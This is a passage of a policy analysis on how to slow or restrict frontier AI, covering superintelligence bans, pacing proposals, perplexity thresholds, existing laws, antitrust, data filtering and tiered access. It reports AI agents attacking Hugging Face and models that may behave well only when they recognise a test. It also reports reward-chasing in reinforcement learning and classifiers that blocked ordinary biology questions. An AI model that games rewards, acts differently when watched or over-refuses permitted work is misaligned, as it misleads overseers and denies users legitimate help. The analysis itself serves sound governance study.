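A ban on superintelligence would not remove any of the models described so far. Claude Mythos Preview could still search for flaws in cryptography. Criminals could still download GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 and retrain them to remove the safeguards, without coming near the draft's limits. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training text. Retraining a model of 100 billion parameters on 10 million tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the level at which monitoring begins. The protein-design tools that could disguise a toxin would also remain available, and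 the draft deliberately allows specialised AI of that kind.

The ban would stop the next increase in these abilities, which would help computer security a lot. If attackers' models stopped improving, defenders could use equally strong models to find and repair the flaws that such models can detect, and fewer of those flaws would remain. The ban would help less in biology, because people would stay vulnerable to a pathogen that an existing model can help make. A ban on larger models also would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face if OpenAI had already built the models responsible.

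A ban on dual-use abilities would deal with these risks more directly. The Sanders and Casar bill combines both kinds of ban, since its precursor traits include hacking and help with weapons. But a law against models that can hack would also take them away from defenders, including the model Hugging Face used to contain the attack on it. Because the bill also forbids possession, it would, read literally, criminalize people who had downloaded a capable open-weight model for honest work. It would not apply to copies outside the United States.

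Help with biological weapons is a better target for a ban, because far fewer people have a legitimate need for it. But a model that can plan experiments with a dangerous virus may also help someone develop a vaccine.

### Definitions that catch today's systems

Del Schlangen argues in Reason that, by the sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies already have. The bill's first precursor trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the sponsors said in September that today's models can "automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. The bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it.

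There is independent evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. Schlangen reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because the company was using AI in its own research. Other traits, such as the ability to deceive, are even broader, because nearly any chatbot can write a convincing scam letter if a user asks for one. The criminal penalties cover reckless as well as deliberate violations, so a cautious company would avoid anything a prosecutor might call a precursor.

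Supporters could accept that their argument requires banning current models if those models really can automate AI research, because they may then be close to the point where a halt comes too late. That position is consistent, but it is a much larger demand than the word "superintelligence" suggests, and it is hard to reconcile with Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI.

The better response is to base the rule on numerical limits. The draft agreement defines superintelligence in general terms, but it counts any unauthorised development above those limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so enforcement doesn't rely on anyone recognising it. A developer would know in advance whether it was breaking the rule, which is a minimum requirement for a law with 20-year sentences. Numerical limits can still stop a large harmless model and allow a small dangerous one, and they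 need regular revision as methods improve.

### The jump when a ban ends

A pause on training doesn't by itself stop companies from buying chips. When the pause ends, they can run much larger training runs than before, and abilities that would have appeared gradually arrive together. Suppose that each year the stock of chips doubles and better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three. After three years there would be eight times as many chips, and a given ability would need 1/27 as much compute. The first training run after the pause could then be effectively 216 times as large as the last one before it, and society would have had no experience with the models in between.

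This is a serious objection to a pause that restricts only training. It hardly applies to a six-month pause, for which the factor would be about 2.4 on the same assumptions. It is also much weaker if the halt covers research, as in the draft agreement, because the factor of 27 then disappears and only the chips accumulate. A government could restrict chips as well. Sanders had already proposed a moratorium on building new data centres in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). This would slow the build-up directly, but it would also badly affect everyone who wants to use existing models.

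Regulators could also lift the limit in steps, for example by raising it threefold a year and requiring tests at each step, so that developers could not use all their stored-up chips at once. This works only if the ban ends as planned. If the agreement collapsed because one country broke it, every other country with chips would have a reason to use them immediately, and nobody could phase the increase. Scher and colleagues recognise that leaving the chips in place gives little time to stop a country that races ahead. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might lengthen that time to a decade or more, but it would also take away much of the benefit of today's AI.

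### The powers needed to enforce it

Anyone with enough chips and skill could break a ban, so enforcement has to be far-reaching. Under the draft agreement, governments would track AI chips, monitor medium-sized training runs, and interview researchers to check that they were not working on banned topics. The Sanders and Casar bill would let a cabinet department decide which advanced systems may go ahead. *Bern notice*, a Blaze Media opinion column, takes the dangers of AI seriously but warns that such a department could become politicised.

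Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse these powers, but argue that an unrestricted race threatens freedom more. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. They add that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict the publication of nuclear research, and that narrow legal powers and transparency could limit abuse.

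The strength of this reply depends on how near superintelligence is. If companies could build it within a few years, the choice is between power concentrated in those companies and power shared among governments, which is easier to correct. If it is decades away, researchers would live under surveillance for a long time to prevent something that was not about to happen. The reply also weakens the longer the halt lasts, because emergency powers that last for decades are hard to take back.

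The agreement's international powers are harder to justify to the people who would live under them. Two governments would start with a veto over the rules for everyone, and countries that refused to join would lose access to advanced chips. Scher and colleagues compare a single superintelligence outside the agreement to a mass thermonuclear exchange, and they would allow members to disrupt a project that sanctions had failed to stop. This might mean sabotage if the project were in a small country, but disrupting a nuclear power's project could start the kind of war that the agreement's supporters also want to avoid.

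## The case for slowing frontier development under shared conditions

Supporters of pacing agree with supporters of a ban that AI companies may soon automate the research that produces better AI, and that nobody yet knows how to keep the result under control. But they want development to continue, at a pace that safeguards can match. They see shared rules as a way out of the prisoner's dilemma between the leading companies, because each would get more time for safety work without falling behind the others. The hard part is agreeing on what to measure and who may tell a company to wait.

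### The July 2026 statement

On 28 July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a saved copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026). The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) gives a figure of 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety (Nolan, 2026).

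The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not yet ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that the signatories did not want a pause, only the ability to slow down later with a third party's support. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

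Many people at rival companies, including some of the most senior, signed the same statement of concern. But signing committed them to very little, and people who wanted quite different limits could all agree that the world needs better tools. Their differences became clearer in the autumn, when Amodei and OpenAI made specific proposals.

### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI progress had become much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the behaviour of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which alarmed him. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

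Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of that period could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so studying them would have taught researchers little about preventing such behaviour. Today's models can do both, and researchers can study how training produces or prevents this behaviour. He believes that even one or two extra years spent on this work could greatly reduce the risk.

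His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with access similar to that of employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, above all China.

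Embedded evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety promises, examine its training methods as well as its finished models, and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators also matter for the later steps, because a company will not slow down for long if it cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same.

Anthropic committed to this step at once, and OpenAI later made a similar commitment. METR had already started working inside Anthropic in August to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's report appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR's staff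 concluded that the public had to rely on their judgement far more than was ideal. The blogger thezvi finds that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, because both have intellectual property to protect.

Bank supervisors keep most of what they learn confidential. People can accept that partly because the supervisors have legal powers to act on what they find. METR, by contrast, can report a problem but cannot order Anthropic to fix it.

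### A law with a waiting period

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He would let states pass stricter rules in most areas. He would keep existing liability, so a company could not escape a lawsuit just by showing it had followed the new law. In passages quoted by thezvi, Amodei rejects the view that liability is enough on its own, a view close to David Sacks's.

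The speed limit is the most concrete part of the plan. A company that trains a model that advances the frontier would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop more capable models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, with an exemption for safety work, and Amodei said the period could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

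A fixed wait slows development proportionally more when progress is fast. Suppose a company needs 180 days to build each new model with the help of the last one. A 60-day wait makes the cycle 240 days, a third longer. If AI later does nearly all the work and cuts the building time to 10 days, the same wait makes the cycle 70 days, seven times as long. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from growing out of control. The real delay would be somewhat shorter, because the company could keep working with its older models during the wait.

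In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically, that dangerous abilities are six model generations away once self-improvement takes off, so six waits would add 84 days. The proposed law would add 360 to 540 days, close to the one or two years that Amodei wants, but only if Congress passes it.

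A more basic weakness is that the wait ends on a fixed date, regardless of what researchers have learned by then. If they find on day 80 that they cannot explain a model's behaviour, the company may still deploy it ten days later unless the agency steps in. The rule therefore depends heavily on how competent and independent the agency is. Legislators would also have to define when a model "advances the frontier", since a company might otherwise avoid the wait by splitting one large improvement into several small ones.

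Amodei still rejects a complete halt as infeasible. He also considers it undesirable, because authoritarian states might build the most powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi objects that Amodei never explains why he is confident about safety, and would like him to say whether he would favour a halt that included every country.

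### OpenAI's capability thresholds

OpenAI published its own principles on the same day as Amodei's second essay. The first is to limit how much smarter than people AI may become, even if it is perfectly aligned, because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is to require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold. For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the test to focus on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing.

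Amodei's wait would let a company go ahead after 90 days unless an agency objects, whereas under OpenAI's thresholds it could not go further until it showed that its safeguards work, which could take a month or many years. OpenAI's rule is stricter as written, but its strictness in practice depends on who judges the evidence, and OpenAI has not proposed anyone.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had explained the idea in more detail on 22 November, in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wants developers to agree on a first limit, set by perplexity together with other measurements, and on what they must achieve before going past it. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the current practice of reading the reasoning a model writes down as it works.

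### How perplexity works

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it has not seen before. At each position in the test text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The evaluator takes the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next and calculates the log-loss, −ln *p*. The loss is 0 when *p* is 1, and it grows as *p* shrinks.

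For a text of *N* tokens, the average loss and the perplexity are:

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

perplexity = *e*ᴸ

Here are two imaginary models on a text of four tokens:

| Token | Model A's probability | Loss | Model B's probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.60 | 0.511 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.386 | 0.40 | 0.916 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 2.303 | 0.20 | 1.609 |
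| Average loss | | 1.151 | | 0.815 |
| Perplexity | | 3.16 | | 2.26 |

Model A's average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among about 3.2 equally likely tokens, compared with about 2.3 for Model B.

Pachocki reports the average loss, which he calls log-perplexity, on OpenAI's internal code. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI began to get groundbreaking results in mathematics from a model at about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.69 for GPT-3.5 to 2.14 for the model at 0.76, and would be about 2 in the next range. The values are so low partly because code is fairly predictable.

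This measure is attractive mainly because nobody has to know in advance which dangerous ability will come next. A test of hacking skills can detect only hacking skills, but better prediction has tended to bring new abilities of many kinds. Pachocki also points out that tests from the time of GPT-2 and GPT-3 soon became too easy, while perplexity remained informative.

The same generality makes it hard to choose a limit. Pachocki admits that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which values. He does not know what will appear at 0.70, so he cannot know whether 0.72 is safe. No model can predict every token, so there is also an unknown floor. As models approach it, smaller improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in ability.

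### What perplexity leaves out

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards. This makes models much better at solving hard problems step by step. But developers measure perplexity on the pretrained model, so the measurement doesn't reflect this improvement.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, made this his first objection when he replied to Pachocki on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the published data and shared Anthropic's own curve. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures he used for OpenAI's models. The last column is Anthropic's version of a general capability index from the research group Epoch AI:

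| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A pretraining limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) notes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all the progress in that period came from later stages of training. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit on it would slow companies down much more now than in 2024.

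Kaplan also expects companies to manipulate their models' measured perplexity once it matters. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, by Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, gives an extreme example. A company could train a very capable model never to use the letter Z. The model would give a probability of zero to any token containing that letter. Because −ln 0 is infinite, a single Z in the test text would then make its perplexity infinite, the worst possible score. An auditor would easily notice this trick but might miss a subtler one. Some changes to how a company trains its models or divides text into tokens could also affect the result without any intent to cheat.

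Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can be the riskier stage. If the rewards are badly designed, a model may learn to chase a high score instead of doing what its developers want. In Anthropic's automated tests, misaligned behaviour became less common as pretrained models grew, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the company's smallest current model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. However, Kaplan warns that the more capable models are also better at recognising a test, so they may behave well only when they think someone is watching.

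He would combine several measures, including capability tests after all training is complete, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would add embedded auditors and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build its successor.

These are good reasons not to rely on perplexity alone, which Pachocki does not propose to do. Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would help if a reasonable third party administers it. Each company now measures perplexity in its own way, but they believe outsiders could easily assemble a common test text to solve this problem. They worry more about a sudden jump when the limit rises, like the one that could follow a ban, and would restrict some pretraining research to prevent it. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, thinks monitoring and the share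 of development done by AI deserve at least as much attention as model performance.

### The rules that already exist

In the United States and Europe, several laws and agreements already place conditions on frontier developers. None of them slows development directly, but each could form part of a pacing regime:

| Rule | Who it covers | What it requires | Who can block a model | Status in December 2026 |
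|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, plus any others the European Commission designates | Testing, reduction of systemic risks, cybersecurity and reports of serious incidents | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market | Duties began in August 2025 and enforcement in August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, with stricter duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | A public safety framework, which the developer must follow, and reports of critical incidents | Nobody, though the state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
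| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same large developers | Similar duties, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Nobody, though the state can seek fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US order of June 2026 | Frontier developers that agree to take part | Government review before public release | Nobody under the order itself | Voluntary |
| White House Accord of 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | No outsider | Voluntary, with no penalties |

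Compute thresholds already have a serious gap. According to IT之家's report on Kaplan's article, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. Some of the world's most capable models may therefore fall below the California threshold. A measure of capability would not go out of date in this way, which favours both perplexity and Kaplan's capability tests.

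Another gap is that the EU's duties mainly apply to models that a company puts on the market, not those it keeps in-house. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to Nolan. SB 53 goes further, requiring the largest developers to summarize for the state the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of frontier models. In September 2026, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called recent incidents a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

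The June order set up a voluntary scheme (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). According to an anonymous policy blog, fn-post (2026), the review period is up to 30 days before release, and the National Security Agency is to write secret tests of hacking ability. The government has nevertheless stopped or delayed models by other means. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that GPT-5.6 was delayed after officials judged it similarly capable.

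The White House Accord creates no new legal requirements, as Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord does not specify who will choose the outside auditors or what standards they will apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Its signatories accept that turning the commitments into law over time may make sense. In October Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill with many of the same ideas.

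### Who sets the threshold and who can say no

These rules and proposals differ most in who decides at what level of ability a company must add safeguards or stop. Under the California and New York laws, each company sets that level in a safety framework it writes itself. The state can punish the company for breaking its framework but cannot make the framework stricter. New York's legislature first passed a version that would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that rule.

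The European Commission has more power, since it can act against a model already on sale. But a developer doesn't need its permission to train a model or use it internally. The US government has stopped a release, but it had published few rules for doing so, so a company cannot know beforehand what level of ability will lead to a suspension.

OpenAI's thresholds would leave the decision with the companies unless they agree on an outside judge. A developer that considered its own safeguards good enough could proceed even if a rival disagreed. Under Amodei's proposal, Congress would set a minimum wait and an agency could extend it, so an official could hold back a model before the company used it to build another. This would transfer much more power to the government than anything in the five existing rules, and it is the part that the companies cannot bring about by themselves.

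### Companies that propose their own rules

Amodei and Altman would have to follow the rules they recommend, but they might also benefit from them. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, expects regulatory capture. Freedom Bunker reports that he also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it. In *When Power Writes the Rules*, deepbitcheesebrew is more sympathetic and does not question Amodei's motives, but worries that the proposals in his earlier policy essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would give more authority to those who already have it.

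Whether slowing development would protect dominant companies depends on the rule. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier burdens whoever is in the lead. If one company is 120 days ahead of another and has to wait 75 days, while its rival's model does not advance the frontier and so is exempt, the lead may shrink to as little as 45 days. A common perplexity limit would also let weaker companies catch up while the leaders waited. Neither rule obviously protects a dominant company, although the leaders would save money if they no longer had to outspend each other.

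Audits and embedded evaluators favour large companies unless the law exempts developers well behind the frontier. The law could also let a body independent of the developers choose how to measure progress, because OpenAI and Anthropic each recommend what suits them. OpenAI has long used perplexity to track its own progress, and Anthropic favours a capability index and a waiting period that it already uses.

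### Antitrust law

Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they offer customers, and a joint slowdown could break that rule. In September 2026, four AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which develops Grok. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement when the other three publicly backed Amodei's first essay, and that this agreement would make subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own for safety reasons and object only to an agreement to do so, Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* reports.

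Safety is not a reliable antitrust defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a professional society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work, but the court held that competitors cannot justify such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. A court might treat a temporary safety limit differently from a ban on price competition, but cautious company lawyers would not want to rely on that.

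Amodei recognised the antitrust problem and asked the government to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. A waiver would have to let companies compare test results and agree on a limit without letting them discuss prices or divide up customers. Crowell & Moring note that even the Accord may raise antitrust concerns, because its signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards.

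The antitrust problem mostly disappears if Congress sets the limit, since the companies would be obeying a law. US courts also generally allow competitors to lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition. OpenAI's proposal carries more legal risk because it asks each developer to commit to a common limit. A company may lawfully make such a commitment alone, but if several companies work out the limit together and then each commit to it, a court could treat their commitments as an agreement.

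## The case for restricting only dangerous capabilities and access to them

Supporters of narrower restrictions would let general development continue and control only the few abilities that could do catastrophic damage, such as breaking into computer systems or altering a virus. A developer can keep such an ability out of its model, or offer it only to people it has checked. Most users would barely notice, because they never need to write an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) or work with a dangerous pathogen. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with unusually broad restrictions, but they took effect in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A company can also adopt such restrictions alone, which avoids the antitrust problems of a joint slowdown.

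### Differential technology development

The theory behind this position is that governments should influence the order in which technologies arrive. Sandbrink and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, point out that some technologies reduce the risks of others or can safely replace them. Governments already promote low-emission technologies for this reason. Sandbrink and colleagues want them to apply the same principle more widely, by delaying technologies that add to a risk and speeding up those that reduce it.

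For dual-use AI, this means holding back what helps attackers and speeding up what helps defenders. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 flaws in a widely used program, and the program's maintainers can repair 20 a day. If the maintainers get the model 50 days before attackers do, they can repair everything it finds. If both sides get it on the same day, attackers have up to 50 days to use the flaws that remain.

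OpenAI applied this principle to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting software flaws that it released to a small group of vetted customers in November. Its researchers had already used the model on Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. They developed working exploits for 948 flaws in its core, 588 of them previously unknown, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. OpenAI sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that the Linux search cost $1.2 million.

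The principle works only if someone can tell in advance which technologies favour defenders and can influence when those technologies arrive. Neither is easy with general-purpose AI, since attackers and defenders can use the same model. Defenders also lose their head start once attackers have an equally good model, so a head start helps more in computer security than in biology, where defenders need longer to respond.

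### Removing hazardous material from training

The most direct way to keep an ability out of a model is to leave the relevant material out of its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this with knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The researchers first used a keyword search, which takes little compute, to flag suspicious documents, then used a small AI model to select which of those to remove. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without the filter, and compared them.

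The filtered models knew much less about the hazardous topics and did just as well on unrelated ones. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing knowledge, using up to 300 million tokens of related text. The models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added only after training. This matters for open-weight models because anyone can retrain them.

However, filtering only limits what a model learns from its training data. The filtered models could still use hazardous information from another source, so the researchers recommend combining filtering with other safeguards. The largest open-weight models also have more than 400 times as many parameters as the filtered models, and may be able to infer some of what the filter removed.

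The Chinese company Moonshot tried filtering on that larger scale in October 2026. It had noticed hacking material in two later stages of training, mid-training (when a model studies more selected text) and reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed the material from both stages of training Kimi K3.1 Pro and kept the general programming tasks, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Moonshot also trained an unfiltered version for comparison.

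On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model, which was filtered, scored 81 percent, and the unfiltered version scored 90.5 percent. Their predecessor scored 33 percent, The Next Web reports. The filter therefore prevented 9.5 points of a 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth, and the released model is still much better at hacking than its predecessor.

One reason may be that the filter came late. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, according to the Austrian site news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, so it kept what K3 had already learned in pretraining. A more likely reason is that hacking is mostly programming. To help with a biological weapon, a model needs particular facts that it cannot easily deduce if they are missing from its training data. But a model that can read a large program and understand why it fails already has much of what it needs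 to attack that program.

Ordinary programmers seem to have lost little from the filtering. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of independent command-line work, compared with 66.4 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. The unfiltered version's score would be better evidence. Filtering mainly hurts defenders who depend on open-weight models, as Hugging Face did during the attack on its systems.

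Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports. This is close to the marginal-risk test and has the same weakness. Each time a closed model gets better at hacking, Moonshot could release a more dangerous open model and still meet its aim.

Filtering is still worthwhile for open-weight models because the alternatives are weak. When the British and US governments tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from helping with exploits or attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Even a good safeguard of that kind would work only until someone removed it.

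### One model with two sets of safeguards

The developer of a closed model can instead leave the dangerous ability in and control who uses it. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, but only approved organisations can use Mythos directly.

When a Fable user sends a request, small AI systems called classifiers check it against written rules about what is allowed. If they flag it, an older and less capable model answers instead, Opus 4.8 for computer security and Opus 5 for biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The classifiers block most biology research, as well as requests to write exploits or carry out penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a system. Organisations that need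 these abilities can apply to one of two verification programmes, for computer security or the life sciences.

The classifiers were crude at first. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that a journalist who asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" in its first week got an answer from the older model. Anthropic had also planned to give worse answers, without telling them, to people who seemed to be developing rival models. Critics objected that academic researchers could not trust their results, and the company soon agreed to tell users when it switched them to a weaker model.

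Anthropic has since rewritten the rules several times. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the number of switches in biology by about 85 percent in August. Fable 5.1 then reduced interventions in computer security by around 60 percent per session, and Fable 5.2 cut the remaining blocks by about 60 percent. If those two figures are comparable, security users now meet about a sixth as many blocks as in June. Part of this reduction came from a policy change that lets Fable look for flaws in software. The company considers the latest safeguards as robust as the previous ones.

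Legitimate users still lose some performance under these restrictions. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with its safeguards on, while Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent. No one ran the test to prepare an attack, so the five-point gap is a rough measure of what legitimate programmers lose.

Biologists lose more from the restrictions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards* points out that questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the older model, which puts some drug development out of Fable's reach. Protein design is one example of what they are missing. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to design proteins that attach to particular targets in the body, an early step in making many drugs. Nearly half the designs worked in the laboratory, compared with 10 to 15 percent for typical methods.

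Users also give up some privacy. Misuse may be apparent only from a series of requests, so Anthropic keeps most customers' data for 30 days to look for patterns. Eligible companies can avoid this, and a system now being tested lets them keep the records on their own servers.

A third arrangement gives customers the model's results without direct access to it. Anthropic's Claude Security runs Mythos on a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Customers can't ask it for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than direct access. Customers don't have to join the verification programme to use it. This is a promising compromise for routine repairs, but it is of little use to someone investigating an unfamiliar attack, who can't say in advance what output they will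 need.

### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI began with a more open approach than the one taken with Claude Mythos Preview, which only about 40 organisations could use in April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). That month OpenAI announced that it would extend its own access scheme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. OpenAI argues in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that risk depends on the user as well as the model, so it can safely offer more to people whose identity and purpose it has checked. It wanted to use clear criteria and automate as many of the checks as possible.

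The scheme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for everyday defensive work such as reviewing code and analysing malware, and individuals can apply. Daybreak Red is for advanced work such as developing exploits in authorised tests. OpenAI measured how many advanced requests its models completed at each level. The figures come from Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches*:

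| Access | Model | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95% |

For this kind of work, approval for Blue made almost no difference. The test covered only advanced tasks, so Blue may help much more with the defensive work it is meant for. OpenAI now applies its standard safeguards to Blue users of its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and relaxes them only for Red, which individuals cannot apply for. Its scheme has therefore become more like Anthropic's, with the strongest abilities going to approved organisations.

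### Leaving viruses out of biological models

Some AI models learn from DNA or protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. They can predict the effects of a mutation or propose a new sequence. Their developers can filter the training data by species, and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, did this with Evo 2, an open-weight model it released with partners in 2025. The developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. They kept bacteria-infecting viruses, which researchers hope to use against infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

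When Evo 2's developers tested it on the group missing from its training data, it was almost useless for predicting how mutations affect the proteins of human viruses, as they intended. That makes it equally useless to a virologist who wants to know which mutations could make a vaccine less effective, though researchers in other fields, such as human genetics, lose little.

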